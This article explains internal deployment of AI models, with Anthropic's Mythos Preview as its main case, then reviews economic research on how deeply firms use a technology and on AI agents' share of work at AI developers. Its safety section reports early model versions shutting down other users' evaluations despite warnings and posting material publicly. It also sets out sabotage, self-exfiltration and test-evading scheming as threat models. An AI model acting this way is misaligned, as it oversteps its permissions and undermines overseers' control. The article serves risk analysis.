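# Internal deployment of AI systems inside firms and the safety review it requires

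## What internal deployment is and why it is reviewed

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for practical work inside a firm. In a stricter sense, the term covers only systems used inside the firm that built them. Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic, is a recent example. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, and announced the model on 7 April. During the six weeks in between, almost nobody outside the company could use it. Even after the announcement, Anthropic restricted the model to a small group of partners, who may use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as the main reason for the restriction.

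Gaps of this kind existed before Mythos Preview. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) collects the public examples, which are few because developers publish little about what they run internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine more than a year before the public could use it.

### Stages that overlap

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. *Training* sets those numbers, and *evaluation* tests what the resulting model can do and how it tends to behave. An *AI agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a command line or access to files, to carry out a task of many steps. *External release* makes the model available to customers or the public. In principle, a company trains a model, evaluates it, perhaps lets its own staff work with it, and then sells it.

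Mythos Preview did not follow that order. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training, and Anthropic's staff began with an early one. Anthropic changed the training at several points when early versions misbehaved in staff use. Most of the evaluations in the system card describe the final snapshot, which differs from the one that staff received in February. Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version, with no safeguards, for some of its tests of dangerous abilities. The name "Mythos Preview" therefore covers several models with different risks, and whether "the model" had passed its evaluations before anyone used it depends on which version is meant.

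Development and use remain hard to separate after a system is first used. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a company can train a system further on its own code, connect it to other systems or split it into variants. No outside customer demands a stable version. When staff use the system for their work, they are also partly testing it, and the developer learns what to change.

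### Who can use it, or what it does

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use almost the same wording, so both define it by who can use the system. Kwon and Casper also distinguish it from development, where a tool exists but does no operational work yet.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this definition leaves out too much. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" within the developer, whether or not outsiders can also use it. These tasks are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure.

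Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the day Mythos Preview was announced, reports that staff were using the model heavily for coding and data generation and that certain customers also had access. Under the exclusive definition, read strictly, the internal deployment had already ended despite this heavy internal use. If a legislator based a duty to review internal deployments on that definition, the duty would lapse when the first customer gained access.

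The exclusive definition can be defended, because Stix and colleagues write about *systems*, by which they mean a model together with such things as its prompts and the databases it draws on. On that reading, a released model that a company has connected to its private code is a separate system that only the company can use. Kwon and Casper seem to need this reading, since their opening example is Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic sells to the public and can also connect to its own codebase. The task-based definition covers such cases without this reading, but it leaves out some high-stakes work. Kwon and Casper also worry about a company applying a highly capable system to its users' private behaviour to make a service more engaging, which is not on the list of privileged tasks.

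Charnock and colleagues prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that no outsider can use. Unreleased models should be distinguished from internally deployed ones because a company may hardly use a model it hasn't released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company does not intend to release. The risk report behind that story also covers a "Model 1", which Anthropic does not expect to be widely used even by its own staff, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by the commentator thezvi.

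| Case | Only the developer can use it (Stix and colleagues; Kwon and Casper) | It does privileged tasks (Charnock and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased model writes training code for its developer | Covered | Covered |
| Publicly sold model does the same work for its developer | Covered only if the internal set-up counts as a separate system | Covered |
| Unreleased model analyses users' behaviour to raise engagement | Covered | Apparently not covered |
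| A bank buys an agent and lets it change its records | Not covered | Not covered |

Both definitions concern developers, so they exclude the bank. But the bank still uses an AI system for practical work on its own data, which counts as internal deployment in the wide sense.

### How a system kept inside differs from a released one

Stix and colleagues name three features that distinguish internal systems: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application. In April 2025 they had to argue mostly from what was plausible, but later disclosures supply some of the examples they lacked.

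Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and running classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous answers. These safeguards often make the model less useful. Inside the company the users are known employees, so relaxing the safeguards seems reasonable, and helpful-only models are the extreme case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal exemption that reached people it was not designed for. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both logging and Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

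Systems with fewer restrictions on what they will answer often have wider permissions too. A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers, while an internal research agent may be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs.

Privileged access means that insiders can use the system before outsiders can. These insiders may be the whole company, a few teams or only the leadership, and other AI systems may also have access. Insiders can sometimes change settings that customers never see, such as the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request. An employee free to rewrite it could tell the model to serve his own interests. Stix and colleagues cite a loose parallel from a public product, xAI's Grok 3. For a time, its system prompt reportedly included an instruction to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation,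 and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm this.

Privileged application is insiders' use of the system for valuable work, above all AI research. The system can help with single queries, take over part of a project, or act as a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions across a project or a whole team's work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and product safeguards, in some settings without frequent human interaction. Although the model had no permission to manage access controls, Anthropic concluded that it could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of the routes to serious harm that it examined.

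### What a review looks for

Much of the AI industry's safety testing developed around public release. METR, a research organisation, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing at release is too late. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because the danger falls mainly on the customer. But a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still on the developer's own computers. Tests run after staff have started using the model cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

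METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but it also asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to monitor that use, and to secure the model's weights before building anything stronger. It compared AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before anyone uses the product.

METR listed three dangers: theft, misuse by employees, and agents that pursue goals nobody wanted. Experience since then has shown that accidents are also a danger, and a more ordinary one.

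An AI agent can cause accidents by pursuing its task too eagerly. A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job. It took down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. While preparing code-related material for a staff member, another early version posted the material on a public web page. Anthropic is fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to finish its task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

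**Sabotage by a misaligned agent.** *Misalignment* is a model's tendency to pursue aims, or use means, that its developers and users did not intend. Over-eagerness is one form of it. Sabotage is a more serious form, in which the agent acts against the organisation, for instance by weakening safety research, planting flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic estimates the risk by assessing separately how likely the model is to attempt sabotage and how likely an attempt is to get past monitoring and security.

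The first estimate is less reliable than the second. Stix and colleagues define "scheming" as the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and a model with a consistent tendency to scheme would try to look harmless in the tests a reviewer runs. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. By August, Axios reported, Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

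An insider can misuse a model even when it works exactly as its makers intended. An employee could use an unreleased model for private ends, or tamper with the training data so that the model's successors stay loyal to him. Testing the model's character does little to prevent this, so a reviewer has to ask who has access, what the logs record and who reads them.

**Theft of the model.** Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring. METR notes that when a company stops using a model, the risks of use end, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. The exposure begins in training, so even a review on the first day of staff use comes late. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders who have never been able to test a model can hardly judge what a thief would gain from it.

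### Firms that build and firms that buy

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general models, are fully exposed to all four harms. They hold the weights, they keep versions without safeguards, and a fault that an agent slips into a training run can pass to the next model. A firm that buys access to a model over the internet normally has no weights to lose. It also tends to receive a later version, with safeguards and some published test results, though it cannot inspect how the model was trained.

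The other risks also apply to firms that buy their agents. The buyer decides which files and permissions an agent has, and these determine what an over-eager agent can destroy. A dishonest employee can misuse a bought agent as well as one built in-house. Anthropic describes sabotage as a threat to powerful organisations that use AI heavily, for example to write large amounts of critical code, and not only to AI companies. When it gave its partners access to Mythos Preview, it urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

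### First use or depth of use

The obvious time to review a system is before a firm opens it to staff for practical work. Such a *first-use review* has a chance of preventing harm. The record of Mythos Preview gives some support for this timing, since all of the severe incidents that Anthropic describes involved early versions. It also gives some reason not to trust such a review too much, because Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk those versions posed when it first let staff use them. There may also be no clear first day of use. Kwon and Casper describe models that start as experiments and gradually become something a company relies on, as they gain permissions and use cases one at a time.

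The alternative is to go by *depth of use*: how much of a firm's work runs on the system, what the system can access, and how much of its output people accept without checking. Anthropic tends to reason this way. It considers serious sabotage very unlikely where people review and rework what a model produces, and is more concerned where models routinely carry out large technical workflows with very little oversight. Its staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models because it was more reliable. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model to date, probably also carries the greatest alignment-related risk, because it is more capable and is used in new ways as a result.

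A firm has to choose a *review trigger*, the event or measured level that makes a safety review due. The trigger could be the date on which use begins or the depth that use has reached. Depth is harder to measure than a date, and a firm that waits for use to deepen may have an accident before the review.

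## How diffusion research separates adoption from depth of use

Economists measured depth of use long before AI agents existed. They call the spread of a new technology *diffusion* and divide it into two kinds. *Inter-firm diffusion* is the spread from one firm to the next, which determines the breadth of adoption, or the share of firms that use the technology at all. *Intra-firm diffusion* is the spread within a firm after its first use, which determines the depth of use. Many economists call breadth the "extensive margin" and depth the "intensive margin". Stoneman and Battisti (2010), in *The Diffusion of New Technology*, apply these margins at every scale from the world economy down to the household.

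Most diffusion research has focused on breadth. In *The diffusion of innovations*, a personal review of the field, Stoneman (2018) calls research on spread within firms "the poor relation" and finds that there is still little evidence on how depth develops and what determines it. One likely reason is that depth costs more to measure. A survey can establish whether a firm uses a technology with one question, but measuring depth requires figures on output, equipment or staff, preferably for many consecutive years.

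### Locomotives and machine tools

In a 1963 study, the American economist Edwin Mansfield examined how US railroads replaced steam locomotives with diesel ones. Railroads made the change over many purchases, so the date of a railroad's first diesel engine doesn't show how much of its traffic ran on diesel five years later. Mansfield therefore looked at how long a firm took to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual diesel use. *Intrafirm diffusion of new technologies* (Fuentelsaz, Gomez and Polo, 2003) describes later studies that applied similar ideas to other equipment. Romeo studied numerically controlled machine tools in ten US industries, Globerman counted the years until paper makers produced all their output on machines with special presses, and Levin and colleagues tracked the spread of optical scanners through the stores of American grocery chains.

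A study of British engineering shows why depth of use matters. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer numerically controlled machine tools, which cut and shape metal by following a program. They found that even many years after the technology's first use, most firms in an industry may own such tools while only a small part of the industry's output comes from them, because the owners do most of their work on other equipment.

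To check whether this was just a late stage of the process, with depth about to catch up, they estimated earlier levels of use from later data, a method called backward projection. On these estimates, spread within firms lagged behind spread between firms throughout the diffusion, so a count of users would have been a poor guide to overall use at any point. The finding about the early years is less secure than the one about the later years because it depends on the projection being right.

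### The arithmetic of breadth and depth

A short formula shows how the two combine. Let *s* be a firm's share of its industry's output, and *d* the share of its own output that it makes with the technology, which is zero for a firm that doesn't use it. Then

share of industry output made with the technology = sum over all firms of (*s* × *d*).

If all firms are the same size, the sum reduces to

share of industry output = adoption rate × mean depth among users.

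Suppose half the firms in an industry use a machine, and each of them makes 10% of its output with it. The machine then accounts for 50% × 10% = 5% of industry output. If adoption rises to 60% of firms and depth of use stays at 10%, the machine's share rises to 6%. If those firms then raise their depth of use to 30%, it rises to 18%. A survey that only counts users would detect the first increase but not the second, which triples the machine's share of output.

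Of the 13-percentage-point increase from 5% to 18%, new adopters would have contributed one point at the old depth of use. Deeper use by the original adopters would have contributed ten. The remaining two come from the new adopters' deeper use.

The example assumes that new adopters use the machine as heavily as existing users do, which overstates their likely use. If they start lower, average depth among users can fall as adoption spreads, even if no existing user cuts back. Suppose 50 of 100 firms use the machine for 10% of their output, and ten more start at 2%. Mean depth among users falls from 10% to about 8.7%, while the machine's share of industry output rises from 5% to 5.2%.

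Firm size can matter even more. Take an industry of ten firms in which one makes half of all output and nine small ones share the rest. If only the large firm uses the machine, for a tenth of its output, the adoption rate is 10%. If only the nine small firms do the same, the rate is 90%. The machine makes 5% of the industry's output in both cases. Such concentration is fairly common. Among the 50 Spanish savings banks that Fuentelsaz and colleagues studied, the three largest owned more than 44% of the cash machines.

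### What counts as depth

The formula measures depth as a share of output. Researchers have also used the share of a firm's equipment that incorporates the technology, or the share of employees connected to it. These measures can differ because a few new machines may produce a large share of the output. Where such figures are missing, researchers look at what a firm does with the technology.

*E-Business Usage Across and Within Firms in the UK*, by Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman, separates adoption from depth of use with data from the third UK Community Innovation Survey, which went to 19,602 enterprises in 2001 and drew 8,173 responses. One question asked how firms had used the internet between 1998 and 2000 and offered four boxes to tick: a basic internet presence, looking up information, letting customers place orders through the site, and trading with other businesses through the site.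 The researchers called a firm a basic user if it ticked only the boxes for presence or information, and an enhanced user if it ticked orders, trade or both.

By this count, 83.2% of the firms used the internet for business in 2000, but only 25.6% were enhanced users, so about three in ten users had gone beyond the basics. The questionnaire had no box for "no use", so the researchers treated the 1,376 firms that left the question blank as non-users. To check this assumption, they looked at 243 firms that had reported internet use in an earlier survey and also answered this one. Only 13 of them had left the question blank, so the error from the assumption is probably small.

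The cited estimate for the United States is 88.6% users and 12.6% enhanced users. If "enhanced" means roughly the same thing in both countries, American firms were ahead on adoption and British firms were ahead on depth of use.

Sophistication is only a rough measure of depth, though. A firm whose website took one order in three years would count as an enhanced user, while a firm whose staff searched for information online all day would count as a basic one. The 25.6% shouldn't be used in the formula above, because it isn't a share of output. Depth is even harder to define when a firm must use several innovations together to gain much from any of them. In *The intra-firm diffusion of complementary innovations*, Battisti and Iona measure it in that case with a weighted index of how intensively British establishments use a set of management practices together.

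Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations take up software and computers, divided this process into stages. In 1990 Cooper and Zmud described six: initiation, adoption, adaptation, acceptance, routinisation and infusion. In the first four stages, a firm looks for a system, decides to invest in it, fits it to its procedures and gets its staff to use it. In routinisation, people come to treat the system as a normal part of the job. In infusion, the organisation uses it to its full potential, which may mean reorganising work around it. Most diffusion studies date a firm's uptake of a technology from adoption, the second stage, while depth of use develops mainly in the last three.

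In 1999, Fichman and Kemerer plotted the share of firms that had acquired a technology and the share that had deployed it, and called the distance between the two curves the *assimilation gap*. They found a very large gap for computer-aided software engineering tools, which are programs for designing and building other programs. Firms had bought the tools but left many of them unused, so a forecast based on purchases alone would have been too optimistic about the technology's future.

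The date a firm "started" with a technology can be counted from when it acquired the technology, first deployed it or began using it routinely. Research on the assimilation gap shows that a firm may acquire a technology long before first deploying it.

### Two explanations of depth

Why does a firm that has a new technology not use it for everything at once? Mansfield's answer was an *epidemic model*, so called because of its resemblance to the mathematics of infection. Information spreads through use. Each machine in operation teaches the firm something about costs and faults, which lowers uncertainty and makes the next purchase easier. If *D* is depth as a fraction of its final level, the model in its simplest form is

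rate of change of *D* = *b* × *D* × (1 − *D*).

Growth follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow at first, when there is little experience to learn from, and slow again at the end, when there is little old equipment left to replace. The number *b* sets the pace. In Mansfield's model, it depends on the technology's profitability and uncertainty and on the firm's size and liquidity (its available cash). Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*b* years, so a firm with *b* = 0.44 a year needs ten years.

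The rival account starts from profitability. At any moment a firm uses as much of the technology as pays, and stops where the next unit would cost more than it brings in. Depth grows later because the price falls or the returns improve. Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, sorted the possible influences on first adoption, and Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman extended the scheme to depth:

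- *Rank effects*: firms differ in size, skills and so on, and gain different amounts from the same technology.
- *Stock effects*: the more others use the technology, the less a further user gains.
- *Order effects*: early users take the best opportunities and leave less for those behind them.
- *Epidemic effects*: firms learn from their own use and from watching others.

A low figure means different things under the epidemic and profitability accounts. If a firm makes 20% of its output with a new machine, then on the epidemic account it is partway along a curve and will reach the end as it learns. On the profitability account, 20% may already be the most profitable share, and the firm will stay there until its costs or returns change. The date of first use is informative on the epidemic account because it shows how long the firm has been learning. On the profitability account, the firm's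 size, its other equipment and how it organises its work are more informative.

In *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, Battisti and Stoneman (2005) found that data on computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering and metalworking were consistent with the profitability account. Depth of use varied with firm size and with the use of complementary technologies and certain management techniques. They found little support for the epidemic effect. Because diffusion researchers often measure a firm's experience by the time since its first adoption, this result is also evidence against using the adoption date to predict depth of use.

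Stoneman and Battisti's earlier paper, *Intrafirm Diffusion of New Technologies* (1997), also found little support for Mansfield's model, but it gave time a larger role. It proposed three main drivers of depth: time since first adoption, firm size and the other technologies in use. Size and other technologies reappear in the 2005 results, but the evidence for time is weak. That doesn't show time is irrelevant, since a firm's characteristics also change over the years and the two effects are hard to separate.

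Learning and profit can both affect how deeply a firm uses a technique. In Stoneman's model, set out in *Intra-Firm Diffusion, Learning and Profitability*, the entrepreneur weighs the expected return on each technique against its variability. With profitability held constant, the shape of the diffusion curve and the speed of diffusion depend on how the entrepreneur learns. An entrepreneur who quickly revises his estimates after a good year will expand his use sooner than a more cautious one who adopted the same machine at the same time.

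### Whether first use and depth have the same causes

The British e-business data include non-users, basic users and enhanced users, which allows a direct comparison. Battisti and colleagues used the 5,822 firms with complete records to estimate how each characteristic of a firm or its industry changed the odds of being in one group rather than another.

| Characteristic | Basic use rather than none | Enhanced use rather than basic |
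| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger firm | More likely | No clear effect |
| Research and development | More likely | More likely |
| New management techniques or organisational structures | More likely | More likely |
| New production or business processes | No clear effect | More likely |
| Higher share of graduates | More likely | No clear effect |
| More internet users in the industry | More likely | Less likely |
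| More enhanced users in the industry | More likely | More likely |

Firms that did research or had recently changed how they were managed were more likely both to adopt the technology and to go beyond basic use. Size and graduate staff also helped firms adopt it, but the researchers found no clear link between either factor and going beyond basic use.

When more firms elsewhere in the industry were online, non-users were more likely to go online too, but existing users were less likely to move beyond basic use. The researchers suggest that competition may explain this, because other firms' enhanced use demonstrates what is possible, while having more users reduces what each can earn from enhanced use. A standard adoption model would have missed this difference because it puts all users in one group and shows only positive effects.

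They also tested whether the choice between basic and enhanced use depended on "no use" being an option, and found no sign that it did. They read this as support for earlier findings that a firm's decision to deepen its use is separate from its decision to start, in the sense that its reasons for starting don't explain how far it went.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers kept variables in the model at a much looser standard of statistical significance than the usual 5%. When they used data from an earlier survey to guard against reverse causation, the effect of industry-wide use on a firm's decision to adopt was no longer significant. Failing to detect dependence between the two choices also does not prove that they are independent.

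The main conclusion recurs in other studies. Battisti, Hollenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Inter and Intra Firm Diffusion of ICT in the United Kingdom*, used separate surveys to compare the use of information and communication technology in Britain and Switzerland. In both countries, different factors drove first use and more intensive use, and new organisational and managerial practices encouraged diffusion. The countries also differed significantly, probably because they had reached different stages of diffusion. Hollenstein and Woerter had already found in Swiss data on e-commerce that the decisions to adopt it and to use it more intensively were independent. Their finding is useful support because Battisti and Stoneman contributed to most of the British work and might have carried the same assumptions from one study to the next.

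### How far a start date predicts depth

The cash machine records of Spanish savings banks are close to ideal for predicting a firm's depth of use from its adoption date, because they cover similar firms and one technology over many years. Fuentelsaz and colleagues followed these machines from 1981 to 1998, as the total grew from 169 to 20,244. For each bank, they estimated how many machines it could eventually use and how long the bank took to go from 10% to 90% of that number.

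The S-shaped curve explained, on average, more than 98% of the variation in each bank's history. Time since first use was therefore a good guide to a bank's depth of use, provided one knew that bank's pace. The pace ranged from two years for the fastest bank to more than 17 for the slowest. Of the 47 banks with usable estimates, 11 took at most five years, 24 took six to ten, and 12 took longer.

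The date a bank reaches 10% can therefore be a poor predictor of its later depth of use. If two banks reach 10% on the same day and follow the simple curve above, but one needs two years to reach 90% and the other needs 17, the slow bank is at only about 16% when the fast one reaches 90%. A third bank that reaches 10% five years after them, but moves as quickly as the fast one, gets to 90% ten years before the slow bank.

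Late starters tended to move faster. Each year that a bank waited before installing its first machine raised its chance of completing the spread in any given year, if it had not yet done so, by about 57%. Fuentelsaz and colleagues think the latecomers had learned from others' experience, which would favour the epidemic account. They concede that the delay could also be a proxy for things they had no data on, such as falling prices or the growing value of a larger network of machines, in which case profitability would explain the pattern just as well. Either way, an early start meant more years of use but a slower spread, and these two effects work against each other.

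Studies of cash machines found that large banks installed their first one sooner. But among Spanish savings banks, the larger ones then took longer to spread the machines throughout the firm. Romeo, Globerman, and Levin and colleagues had also found this slower spread within large firms for other technologies. Romeo suggested that a large firm must invest more to reach a given depth of use and may take longer to decide. A list of firms ordered by adoption date would therefore have many large firms near the top that still did most of their work the old way. However, size made no clear difference to enhanced internet use in Britain.

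Even with delay, size, branch size and finances in the model, about two-fifths of the variation in pace between savings banks remained unexplained. The estimates also depend on some awkward choices. Cash machines did not simply replace an older machine, so there was no natural ceiling, and the researchers inferred one from the growth of each bank's deposits. They treated banks that merged in the 1990s as one firm from the beginning. They also assumed that the technology stayed the same throughout, which they admit may be unrealistic for computing equipment.

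The British e-business study can't show how a firm's own experience affects its depth of use, because its data come from a single point in time. Battisti and colleagues included experience in their theory but had no way to measure it. They could compare firms with different depths of use in 2000, but they didn't know how long any of them had been online.

A firm's adoption date also depends on how the technology is defined. Stoneman asks whether researchers should follow a technology as a whole or each of its generations separately, for example computers in general or third-generation computers. Researchers usually follow the technology as a whole. A firm that has long used computers may still be new to the latest generation, and the two start dates will be decades apart. Depth of use can also fall. Stoneman and Battisti saw hints in their 1997 data that firms use older technologies less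 extensively as newer ones arrive, although the date of first use does not change.

The studies of locomotives, machine tools and cash machines measured how much of the work a technology did. Depth of AI use also depends on what an agent is permitted to do, and a manager can grant a permission in an afternoon. The studies covered nothing comparable, so they cannot be used to estimate how quickly this part of depth can change.

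## How deeply firms use AI agents today

There is no standard unit yet for how deeply a firm uses AI agents. Mansfield could measure a railroad's use of a new technology as a share of its traffic, but companies report their use of agents in shares of code, hours of running time, dollars a day and ratings of tasks. Many of the published numbers come from firms that build or sell agents.

### Breadth

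In 2025, 40% of US employees reported using AI at work, according to a report from Anthropic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day.

For *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, Anthropic and its partner Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025. Of these, 57% said their organisations used agents for multi-step work, and 42% trusted agents to lead development work under human oversight. The 57% figure is likely too high for firms in general, because the respondents make technical decisions for their organisations and so probably know more about agents than most managers, and because Anthropic sells agents.

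The wording of a survey question can also change the adoption rate even if no firm changes what it does, so two rates are comparable only if the question stayed the same. For example, a bakery whose bookkeeper drafts letters with a chatbot should answer no if asked whether it uses AI to produce its goods or services, but yes if asked whether it uses AI in any business function.

### Depth in ordinary firms

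Many businesses connect Claude, Anthropic's model, to their own software through an interface (API). *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports Anthropic's finding that 77% of companies' API usage followed automation patterns, in which the user often hands over a whole task instead of working on it with the model. This percentage is weak evidence of how much of a firm's work runs on Claude, because a firm that only had Claude process one invoice a month would still count as fully automated.

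OpenAI measured intensity more directly for users of Codex, its coding agent, by estimating how long a person would need to do the tasks they requested. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who had requested a task that would take a person more than 30 minutes rose to 80.6%, and the share who had requested one of more than an hour rose to 70.2%. The share requesting more than eight hours of work grew fastest, though from a low base. A single long request puts a user over a threshold, so these figures show how many people have tried delegating long tasks, but not how much of their week such tasks take up.

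Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, half of an ordinary working week. That average leaves out everyone who doesn't use it. Anthropic also examined about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

The closest figure to an economist's measure of AI agents' share of output covers public code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 4.5% of all public commits, or saved changes, on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That is about 2.6 million commits a week. The figure includes hobbyists' work and excludes firms' private code, so it is a rough guide to business use.

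Anthropic (2026) has also begun to publish measures of how complex users' tasks are, how much autonomy users give Claude and how often Claude succeeds. It obtains these measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. This makes it easy to measure depth of use across many users, but Anthropic is using its own model to evaluate its own product.

### Code shares at AI developers

AI developers probably use agents more deeply than any other firms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Decoder's headline about the same publication put the share at over 90%. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that 50% of new code at Google is AI-generated.

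These percentages don't show that Anthropic uses AI more deeply than Google, because the two companies may be counting different things. "Merged" code has been added to a company's shared codebase, while a company could count code as "new" before that point. It is also unclear from either term whether a function that an engineer drafted and an agent revised counts as written by AI. The companies report the figures themselves, and outsiders cannot verify the counts.

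Code is also only part of the work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cautions that an eightfold rise in code output overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as an example of *Amdahl's law*. If agents make a fraction *p* of a project's work *k* times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

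If writing code takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents wrote code instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. To go faster than that, the company must speed up the other half. If it does so by having people review less, its depth of use increases even though its agents write no more code than before.

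### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also tries to measure research work beyond code with its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. O*NET is a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI found O*NET's descriptions too broad for AI research, so it listed more than sixty tasks of its own and rated how far current AI systems automate each one.

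| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with look-ups, ideas or polishing text | Work as they did before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts |
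| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the output |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where Claude collaborates, or AL4, where it leads, so Claude collaborated on roughly 64%. Anthropic found no area at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, choose a solution, and build, test and deploy it without a person.

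"Leads" therefore means less at AL4 than it does in everyday English, because a person still makes the request and approves the result. The definition doesn't specify how careful that approval must be, so a glance and a full day of checking both qualify. This makes the index a better guide to who does the work than to how well anyone oversees it.

The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Any such index also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If AI leads a quarter of all tasks by number, it could lead much more or much less than a quarter of the hours.

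Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast compared with older technologies. The fastest of the Spanish savings banks took two years to spread its cash machines. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic kept replacing its models with more capable ones during those months.

According to the same disclosure, Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

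### An outside check at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how deep use of AI affects the speed at which Anthropic's models improve. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to unpublished model results and interviews with staff, so the assessment did not rely on Anthropic's own interpretation of its data.

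METR estimates that AI agents were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they were from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate is based on benchmarks of easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement.

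Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

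Staff also told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, not through fully autonomous contributions. This is consistent with an index that has nothing at AL5. Readers can check little more than this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too.

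### Agent use at OpenAI

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agent use can therefore differ by a factor of about twelve between colleagues in the same organisation, which a company-wide average would hide.

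Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays (24.8 hours) for every day a person worked. This is possible because a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly objects that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the research. The number of experiments per active experimenter did reach a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown as well. "Researcher" is also a broad label here, covering people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the usage counts miss some of the tools.

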